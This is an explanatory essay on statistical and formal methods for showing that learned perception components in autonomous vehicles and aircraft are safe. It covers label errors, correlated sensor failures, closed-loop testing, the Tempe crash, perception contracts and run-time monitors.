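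The records need enough detail to show how a component failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend CBI to logs that record a classifier's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, and find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A carmaker that wants to use fleet data in a safety case should therefore record the type of every failure from the start, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

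### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that testers can tell when the detector has failed. Testers usually judge this by comparing its boxes with human labels, which also contain errors.

In *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, Chan, Li and colleagues (2024) checked the vehicle labels in KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 frames from the KITTI benchmark. They judged 612 boxes, or 8.2%, to be wrong, mostly because they contained no visible vehicle. A perfect detector would appear to miss those "vehicles" and fail the stopped-car example's limit of 4.9% misses.

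Chan and colleagues then relabelled the frames under three sets of rules and found that about 10% of labels remained open to interpretation. One set allowed an error of 3 pixels, which can make the smallest permitted box, 15 pixels square, 44% larger in area. The original and enlarged boxes have an IoU of 0.69, just below the 0.7 that KITTI requires for a car, so two careful people could label the same car and draw boxes that don't count as a match.

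Missing labels are more common than wrong ones. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Experts then checked samples of the images. The original labels lacked 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a street dataset, and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that the annotators were sure about, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of KITTI's original total. The new labels still lack 3.8% of objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

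Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly left their ranking unchanged. The original labels are therefore good enough for ranking detectors in a benchmark, but a safety case depends on the scores themselves.

Missing labels can also make a detector look safer than it is, because people and detectors tend to overlook the same faint or half-hidden objects. Suppose labellers overlooked 300 of the 10,000 cars in a test set. The detector misses 400 cars, including 150 of those 300. Testers will count 250 misses among 9,700 labelled cars, a rate of 2.6%, when the true rate is 4%.

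Testers can examine every disagreement between detector and label by hand, which removes the empty boxes. This review won't reveal the 150 cars missing from both the detector's output and the labels, because they produce no disagreement. To find those cars, testers need another source, such as a later frame in which the car is closer. They also need to audit a sample of the images to estimate how many such cars remain. Without that audit, there is little reason to trust a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

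### After retraining

A retrained detector starts with no clean test record of its own. The team can easily replay the recorded encounters to it, but each replay slightly weakens the evidence. A detector whose failure rate is just above the acceptable limit has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a team tests ten such versions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep that chance within 5%, the team has to cut each version's chance of passing by luck to 0.5%, which takes 53,000 encounters without a failure instead of 30,000. This correction fails if developers study the failures and train the next version to avoid them, because the recordings have then become training data.

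Comparing the old and new versions on the same encounters reduces labelling, because people need to check only the encounters where the two disagree, but it doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed. The new version's failure rate is at most the old one's plus the rate at which the new version fails where the old one succeeded. Bounding that second rate below 1 in 10,000 again takes 30,000 encounters.

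Some of the operating record from before a change can still serve as a prior. Salako and Muhammad mention work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use CBI to argue from safe operation before a software change to safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. For a conventional program, an engineer can sometimes support this assumption by identifying the line that fixed a bug. Retraining changes millions of parameters at once, and a model that performs better on average can still fail in fog where the old one didn't. An assessor who assigns the assumption 90% confidence should be able to justify that figure over a lower one, such as 50%.

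Simulated encounters are the easiest to repeat. A run of 30,000 without a failure shows that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 encounters inside the simulator, where all of SMIRK's evidence came from. To extend that result to the road, testers could recreate real encounters in the simulator and look for cases where the detector fails on the real recording but passes the simulated one. If they find none in 300 encounters, such cases could still make up 1% of real encounters, a hundred times the failure rate they wanted to prove. So simulation is good for finding failures, but a safety case can't use it to show that failures are rare on the road without a great deal of real testing.

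### Two sensors instead of one

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each fail in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 of 100 million. Testing that joint failure rate directly would take 300 million encounters. Testing each detector separately takes about 37,000 encounters per detector, rather than the 30,000 needed for one detector alone, because both results have to hold at once.

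Independence is doing nearly all the work here. For two detectors with the same small failure rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures, Gottschalk and colleagues derive:

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p<sup>2</sup>

With p = 1 in 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, both detectors fail about once in a million encounters. The second detector therefore makes failure about 100 times rarer, but it would make failure 10,000 times rarer without this correlation, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible.

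Gottschalk and colleagues found error correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small image classifiers. Using different network designs hardly changed the correlations, and using separate training data reduced them only somewhat. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made each network worse. Errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where the networks were most certain. Some of these shared errors may be label errors, since two networks that correctly recognise a mislabelled image will both be marked wrong.

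Those networks sorted handwritten letters and tiny photographs. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide figures for real driving sensors. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of the table follow from their percentages:

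| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because the data include objects that are mostly hidden from view, and a different pair of detectors would give different numbers. The rates also count misses of single objects in single frames, not failed encounters. But even within 10 metres, where the sensors have their best view, the correlation is 16 times the 0.01 in the example above. If the correlation were the same for rare failures, adding the second detector would reduce the failure rate about sixfold, not ten-thousandfold.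 It may not be the same, because the rare failures that matter may have different causes from the frequent misses of distant objects.

Cao and colleagues didn't include radar, and comparable figures for it are hard to find. There are physical reasons to expect a lower correlation in some conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that direct sunlight blinds a camera while a radar goes on measuring distances. The same paper warns that software can corrupt or delay sensor data before the car combines it, for example when a picture freezes.

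Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a correlation is low enough takes about as many trials as testing the combined system directly, in this case hundreds of millions. Testers can instead run both detectors on the same encounters and count joint failures. If there are none in 30,000, a safety case can claim from the data alone that the pair fails together in fewer than 1 of 10,000 encounters, whatever the correlation. Any stronger claim needs an argument about why the two sensors would fail for different reasons.

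## When does a component that passes its tests still make the system unsafe?

A car can be unsafe even when its detector meets its requirement in a test with enough independent encounters, correct labels and the same mix of weather as on the road. The requirement may measure the wrong thing, or driving may produce inputs that no recording contains. Improving a component can also disrupt the parts that use its output, and two parts can each work as designed but be incompatible.

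### Mistakes that matter to the planner

A detector that reports a ghost car in a parking lot loses as much average precision as one that reports a ghost car in the lane ahead. Engineers can correct this by hand, for example by giving more weight to nearby objects. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, derive the weights from a planner instead. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to forecast where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this network twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. The score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far apart the two forecasts are:

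PKL = sum over future moments and places of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the forecast probability that the car will be in a given place, based on the true objects, and Q is the same probability based on the detected objects. Suppose that with the true objects the car drives on with probability 0.8 and stops with probability 0.2. A falsely detected object in its lane changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, so the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.4. A falsely detected object in the parking lot leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the divergence is 0.

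When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles per scene from the true list, PKL got worse the closer or faster those vehicles were, while the nuScenes benchmark's own score hardly changed. They also asked paid online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where the two scores disagreed. Of 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL's ranking. This shows that PKL matches people's intuitions better, but not that it predicts crashes. Some of the workers' comments also suggest that they misunderstood the task.

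Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared several scores with actual driving in a simulator. They put 16 lidar detectors into the same automated car, drove each over 36 routes, and calculated how closely each score tracked the number of collisions:

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.955 |
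| nuScenes score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

Simple weighting by distance did best, and the two planner-based scores did worst. Neither planner-based score is PKL itself, but both work on the same principle. The order of the scores isn't settled, because with 16 detectors a measured correlation of 0.770 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.92, and eight of the 16 were half-trained versions of the other eight. Still, the burden of proof is now on anyone who wants to replace average precision with a planner-based score.

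Planner-based scores are also impractical for a supplier in one respect. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that they are comparable only if they come from the same planner, which engineers must verify first. Later work has therefore moved towards geometry. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats a detection as unsafe if it places the nearest surface of an object too far away, since the car would brake too late. An ordinary overlap score does not distinguish this error from placing the surface too near. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes simple bounding-box constraints that need no planner, and checks them against collision rates in simulation. *EPSM* (2025) scores objects and lane markings together, and states that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle.

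The false premise in all these cases is that finding a given share of objects is enough for safety, regardless of which objects the detector misses. A better requirement catches this problem by counting only the errors that matter in a given scenario, as the hazardous error rate in Salay and colleagues' risk budget already does.

### Small errors that build up

A test on recorded images doesn't show how a steering network handles the results of its own errors. The images were recorded while someone else drove the car down the middle of its lane, so if the network steers slightly left, the next image still shows the road from the middle. On the road, the next image would come from slightly further left.

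*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and online tests of three public networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles. Each network went through both kinds of test in 90 simulated scenarios. Offline, the network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. Online, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

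| Number of scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Share in which the tests disagree | 45.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

When a network passed the offline test, it failed the online test in at least three out of four scenarios. A network failed offline but passed online in only two cases, where the road was too short for the car to drift far. An earlier study by the same group, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found that the two tests disagreed in 44% of 50 scenarios for one of these networks and 34% for another.

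The 2.5° limit came from calculating that, at 30 km/h, a steady error of that size takes the car a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. By the same calculation, a steady error of 1° takes the car a metre off course in about seven seconds, so a network can pass by a wide margin and still steer the car out of its lane. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° in every image, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres. The average error also ignores direction, so it can be the same whether errors alternate between left and right and largely cancel out, or all point left and accumulate.

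Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which offline testing would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting that offline and online tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

These networks had learned from a sunny video, but the scenarios included snow and fog. Each network failed online in at least 72 of the 90 scenarios, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern system. Codevilla, López and colleagues had already found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two models with identical offline error can drive very differently, and this problem persists in better models. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar tested 82 variants of a stronger driving model in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Two offline measures from the 2018 paper had correlations of only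 0.22 and 0.56 with driving quality. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation in driving quality unexplained.

All of these networks control the car directly. A detector's output first passes through a tracker and a planner, which can absorb many small errors. This may explain why Schreier and colleagues found much higher correlations. But they scored each detector on drives in which it was in use, so the test data included the situations that detector had led the car into. A supplier who tests on recordings from another car doesn't have data from those situations.

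Testing on recorded images wrongly assumes that the component's inputs don't depend on its outputs. A stricter requirement that limits errors in the same direction over several seconds would catch a steady drift, but recorded images can't show what the network does once the car is a metre off centre. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) points out more generally that nobody can anticipate the chain of causes from small prediction errors to a failure. Testers therefore need to run the component in a closed loop. Borg and colleagues did this with SMIRK and saw two collisions that no image test could have shown. The result of such a test applies to the component combined with the particular planner and car used.

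### Improvements that make the system worse

Replacing one learned part without changing the others can introduce errors even when the new part is better. Suppose a depth estimator places everything a metre too near, and a detector trained on its output has learned to add the metre back. If engineers correct the estimator, the detector starts placing everything a metre too far away.

Retraining the detector cures that. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, study a more stubborn problem that they call a self-defeating improvement: the upstream model gets better on its own test, and a downstream model gets worse even after retraining. They split the downstream model's error, beyond what the best possible system would make, into three parts:

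excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error is the error that even an ideal downstream model would make with the input it receives. It can grow when the upstream model's test measures the wrong things. The approximation error arises when the type of downstream model that the engineers chose can't make use of the input, for example because it can only draw straight boundaries between classes. The estimation error arises when there is too little training data, or the training is too imperfect, to find the best model of that type. An upstream improvement can reduce the upstream error but increase either of the other two by more.

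Two upstream models that feed the same downstream model may also make errors that complement each other. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which two classifiers make opposite mistakes and a third model combines their outputs into perfect answers. If one classifier becomes perfect, the combined answers get worse. In another example, one classifier improves by becoming identical to the other, and the system loses information that only the old version supplied. The same could happen in a car with a camera and a lidar if a new lidar detector finds more objects overall but no longer finds the ones that the camera misses.

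Their driving experiment used KITTI. A stereo network estimates disparity, meaning how many pixels each point shifts between the two pictures. Software turns this into a cloud of 3D points, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in the cloud. Wu and colleagues trained the disparity network in two ways, and the new version cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21 pixels. They then trained two types of detector on the output of each version. The table shows average precision in percent:

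| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians within 20 m, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians within 20 m, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The drop for cars is small and might change with another round of training, but it has a plausible explanation. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same small pixel error displaces an object at 50 metres about 25 times as far as one at 10 metres. The new network was more accurate within 20 metres (an error of 1.21 pixels instead of 1.32) and less accurate beyond 40 metres (1.20 instead of 1.12), and most cars are far away.

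That can't explain the drop for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new network was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the training. The detectors had also learned from distant pedestrians, whose shapes the new network rendered less accurately, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new network gave better results than the old one with both Point-RCNN (34.2 against 30.5) and Frustum PointNet (46.1 against 44.1). But Point-RCNN still did no better than the 34.4 it had achieved with the old network and all the pedestrians, so a team using that detector would have gained nothing from the better disparity network.

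The component case fails here because it assumes that a new version with a lower error is at least as safe as the old one. A better requirement would have caught the problem for cars, since a limit on depth error at long range follows directly from where the cars are. The same limit would also have rejected the new network for pedestrians, but only by luck. An engineer concerned about pedestrians within 20 metres would have required accuracy at that range, and the new network would have met that requirement. Engineers could find the drop in pedestrian detection only by retraining and retesting the detector.

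### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did.

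The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor faults. The software then had to classify her, because it used an object's class to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally follow that lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
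| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but whenever the object's class changed, it discarded them and treated the object as new. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software never kept them long enough to predict this.

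The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and to rely on the human operator to respond. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

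If the car had braked earlier, it could have braked gently. Within the deceleration limits Uber had set for the software, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it had enough room to stop until about 2.3 seconds before.

The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The prediction software is therefore only part of the explanation, but it is the part relevant to component testing.

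The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but the change of class did the damage, because it deleted her track. An analyst ranking the possible confusions by severity might well have put "pedestrian taken for bicycle" near the bottom, since a planner should avoid hitting either. A detector that called her a bicycle throughout would have made more classification errors than one that was right half the time, yet it might have been safer, because the software would have kept her earlier positions.

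Salay and colleagues base their component case on the premise that all other parts work as designed, which was true in Tempe. The false premise was that misclassifying an object does little harm as long as the object stays on the list. A better requirement on either side of the interface would have caught the fault. Engineers could have limited how often an object's class may change, or required the prediction software to keep the object's past positions when the class changes. Uber chose the second after the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through its new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The new version also classified the woman correctly and included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the positions would have helped on its own.

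A second interface problem had removed a safeguard. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Each system could pass its own tests even though the two could not run together. Uber later changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority, so that both systems could stay on.

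### Is the specification to blame?

Defenders of component-level cases can reply that each of these failures comes from a bad specification, not from splitting the system into parts. The mathematics supports this reply. If a component meets one of the sufficient conditions from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* and the car still crashes too often, one of the assumptions about the rest of the car must have been false.

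The reply is hard to refute but less informative than it sounds, because after any crash someone can write down the requirement that would have prevented it. The useful test is whether engineers could have written that requirement beforehand, knowing only a short list of facts about the rest of the car. The braking example in the same paper shows how easily a fact gets left out. It treats false detections as harmless because a car that keeps stopping for nothing is useless but not unsafe. That is true on the example's road, which has stationary obstacles but no traffic behind the car that could hit it when it stops.

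By this test, the defenders are right about detection scores and largely right about Tempe. The Tempe flaw can be described in one sentence about ordinary software: the tracker deletes an object's history when its class changes. An engineer who read the design could have put that on the list, and contracts between components exist to get such behavior written down.

The reply is weaker where the neighbouring part is itself a learned model. Wu and colleagues had to train a detector to find out that noisier data on distant pedestrians would make it worse at finding near ones, which they could not have learned from any design document. They observe that learned models rarely behave like modules because they lack an explicit specification. They suggest, among other remedies, restricting what passes between models, for example by calibrating a classifier's outputs so that their distribution changes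 less between versions. That may reduce the harm from an update, but engineers would still have to retest the downstream models each time. The steering networks raise a different difficulty, since a requirement for them has to cover situations that arise only from the network's own errors, and a list of facts about the rest of the car doesn't include those situations.

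## Can contracts and run-time monitors carry component evidence into the whole system?

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees when its surroundings meet stated conditions. Such a contract could have recorded the fault in Tempe. For perception, engineers prove that the controller keeps the car safe as long as every perception error stays within a stated set, then test how often the network's errors stay within that set.

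### The two statements

Let x be the true state of the car (its position in the lane, for example) and e the environment, such as the light. The network reports h(x, e), the controller turns a report y into a command g(y), and the car moves to the state f(x, g(y)). R is a set of safe states, and M(x) is the set of reports that are acceptable in state x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the two conditions:

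Correctness: for every x in R and every y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R

Conformance: for every x in R and every permitted e, h(x, e) is in M(x)

If both hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it, because each report leads to another state in R. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls M a perception contract. It explains that engineers can prove correctness but must test conformance, because nobody can define mathematically which images a camera might take from a given position.

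As a small invented example, take a car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Its centre can be up to 0.8 metres from the middle of the lane, and that range is R. Once a second, the network reports the offset and the controller moves the car back by half of it. Wind and the slope of the road push the car up to 0.1 metres either way:

new offset = true offset − reported offset ÷ 2 ± 0.1

The new offset stays within 0.8 metres if the true offset minus half the reported one is between −0.7 and 0.7. So the contract is:

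2 × true offset − 1.4 ≤ reported offset ≤ 2 × true offset + 1.4

When the car is in the middle of the lane, the network's estimate of its offset can be wrong by up to 1.4 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge (+0.8 metres), the estimate must be between 0.2 and 3.0 metres. Underestimating the offset there by more than 0.6 metres takes the car out of its lane, but overestimating it by 2 metres does no harm. An ordinary accuracy score would rate that harmless overestimate as worse than an underestimate of just over 0.6 metres.

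Suppose a broken network always reports an offset of zero. It meets the contract whenever the car is within 0.7 metres of the middle. If all the test images come from a well-driven car, this network scores 100%, and a car using it could drift out of its lane in nine seconds. The contract prevents this only if testers cover the whole range in "every x in R" and collect images from the edges too. This partly addresses the problem of steering networks that passed on recorded images and then drifted, because the contract specifies which off-centre positions the recordings have to include.

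Engineers can derive such a contract with *Pacti* (2023), a tool that takes a contract for the whole vehicle and one for its controllers and calculates what the object detector has to guarantee.

### Contracts learned from data

Real vehicles also have a heading, and real networks make errors that vary across the lane. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) fit straight-line segments to a lane network's typical reports. They then compute the largest set of reports around these segments that keeps the vehicle safe, and measure how many of the network's actual reports fall inside it. Over 90% did in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the lane. Astorga and colleagues use a learning program that proposes a contract covering all the errors on a set of sample images. A prover then searches for a case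 in which that contract would let the car leave R. If it finds one, the program proposes another contract.

They also recommend checking the network against the contract during test drives, in places where other instruments measure the car's true position. Watching only the car would miss some of the network's errors, because a car may stay in its lane on a dry road despite an error that would have put it in the ditch on a wet one.

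*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The algorithm learns a contract from data and calculates every position the aircraft could reach under it. If any of those positions lie outside the approach corridor, the algorithm drops the lighting conditions with the largest errors and starts again. After 12 rounds, it had found a range of light levels and sun angles for which it could prove that the aircraft would stay in the corridor under the contract. The range was irregular because glare at certain sun angles impaired the network in normal daylight, but sun at the same angles helped it in dim light. When the simulated aircraft flew in the excluded conditions, it left the corridor in 8 of 10 landings. The method can therefore help to define an operational design domain with boundaries that people would be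 unlikely to draw by hand.

The safety proof is weaker than it looks because it covers only landings in which every report meets the contract. In 30 further simulated landings within the permitted light, 29,590 of about 30,000 reports (98.6%) met it, leaving an average of about 14 per landing that didn't. All 30 landings still stayed in the corridor, but by the rule of three, 30 successful landings can't exclude a failure rate of nearly 10%. The proof makes a much lower rate plausible but doesn't establish one.

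The group extended the method in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which requires a measure of the vehicle's distance from its target to keep falling, so a proof shows that the vehicle settles on its course as well as staying within bounds. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a component a separate contract for each situation, with a degree of belief that grows with the evidence. In principle, the detector's guarantee could serve as evidence for the planner's assumption, which is what a component-level safety case needs. But the paper evaluates only single components and leaves joining them to future work.

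*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for systems that combine software and machinery, finds that published proofs often don't state the assumption that links perception to safety. One of its better examples assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A limit of 13 misses in 55 frames for the stopped-car detector would have the same form.

### TaxiNet: a table in place of a camera

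A contract does not quantify the risk to the whole system when the network breaks it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate this risk for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35° away from it.

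Păsăreanu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They divide the distance into five positions and the heading into three directions.
2. They run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it reports each value for each true value.
3. They remove the camera and the network from the model and put these error rates in their place.
4. They add simple rules for the controller (go straight, turn left or turn right) and for how the aircraft moves.
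5. PRISM, a program that analyses systems with random steps, calculates the probability of breaking either limit.

This is the table for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The 10.7% is the dangerous entry. If the aircraft points right and the network reports left, the controller may turn it further right.

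They also tested a guard, a set of rules about values inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it gives up. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network got the heading right on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images.

The paper shows the resulting probabilities as curves. Working through its published error rates by hand, for an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead, gives these chances of having broken either limit:

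| Steering decisions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 9.1% |

The guard roughly halves the risk, but the risk in both columns is still too high for any airport to accept. This is partly because the model is coarse, and every turn moves the aircraft a whole position sideways. Still, the calculation shows that an aircraft in perfect position makes an unnecessary turn in 39% of its decisions, which "70% accurate" doesn't show.

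### What the table leaves out

The table gives one error rate for each true position or heading, whatever the light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones and found that the network got the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then recalculated the risk over 40 steps for an aircraft that almost certainly starts on the line and straight:

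| Light | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Watson and colleagues use a joint table for position and heading. The single table overstates the risk tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark. An airport that used the system only in daylight might reject it needlessly, and one that used it at dusk would seriously underestimate the risk.

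Splitting the tables by light helps only with causes that somebody has thought of. Within each table, the model treats errors on successive images as independent. The quickest way for the aircraft to fail takes two errors in a row, an unnecessary right turn and then a report that hides it. If one puddle causes both, the true risk is higher than the product of the two error rates. A more detailed analysis of the closed loop doesn't remove this recurring problem of clustered misses.

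*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that the rates are only estimates. It replaces them with cautious bounds that vary smoothly with the state. These bounds protect against having too few images, but not against puddles. One of its case studies is an emergency braking system with a realistic detector, tested in a simulator.

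The guard has a similar gap. An aircraft facing a low sun gets ten nearly identical images, so if one is rejected, the next probably will be too. Ten rejections in a row would therefore be more likely than about three in 100 million, the figure that results if each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection. The model also assumes that no time passes while the camera tries again, whereas a real aircraft keeps rolling.

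### A checker that needs no error rates

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) take the opposite approach and assume nothing about the network. They analyse only the controller and the aircraft, and compute the weakest condition on the network's reports that keeps the aircraft safe. Some errors do not affect safety. For example, in a version with three positions and three headings, the network can give nine possible reports for an aircraft that is on the right and points right. Three of these are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left.

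A small program with seven internal states can enforce such a condition during operation by watching the sequence of reports. After a right turn from the centre line, for example, it accepts only a report that makes the controller turn back, and the system aborts on any other report. PRISM confirmed that, with this program running, the modelled aircraft never breaks its limits, however bad the network is.

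This guarantee is real but narrow. The modelled aircraft starts in a known position and moves exactly as commanded, so the checker can in effect calculate its position from the commands alone. With a gust of wind or a wet surface, the commands would no longer determine where the aircraft is. The probability of an abort also tends towards 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Aborts are manageable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop and call for a tug, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway doesn't have that option.

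### Types of monitor and how well they work

TaxiNet's guard and checker are run-time monitors, which check a component during operation and can reject its output or trigger a fallback. Monitors differ mainly in what they compare the output with.

Some monitors look for unfamiliar input, as SMIRK's autoencoder did. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three such methods on four networks that classify tiny photographs. The study set each method to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, then counted how many familiar ones it also rejected. When the unfamiliar images were random noise, one method, ODIN, had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on one network and 99.8% on another. The second network assigned higher confidence to noise than to real photographs, and ODIN relied on that confidence. When the unfamiliar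 images were ordinary photographs from another collection, every combination of method and network rejected at least 46% of the familiar images. Newer methods may do better on larger images, but a monitor's score on one network can't transfer to another network or to a retrained version of the same one.

Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty by running it several times with small random changes and comparing the answers. That takes time, and Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network that needed 128 runs per image. They also describe an approach that needs less computation, in which a second network learns to predict when the first will be wrong.

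Consistency checks compare an output with earlier outputs or with another sensor. Comparison with earlier outputs would have flagged the changing classes in Tempe, but it would have passed the lane network that always reports zero, because its output never changes. Comparing sensors can reveal such lasting errors. In the nuScenes counts by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed within 10 metres, but only 24% beyond 50 metres.

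The last type is a simple checker that can override a complex component, such as a rule that brakes when radar shows an object is too close. Engineers can verify such a rule completely, but it still depends on correct input. If it takes its distances from the same object list the planner uses, it won't brake for a pedestrian the detector missed.

| Monitor | Errors or unfamiliar inputs caught | Good outputs or inputs rejected |
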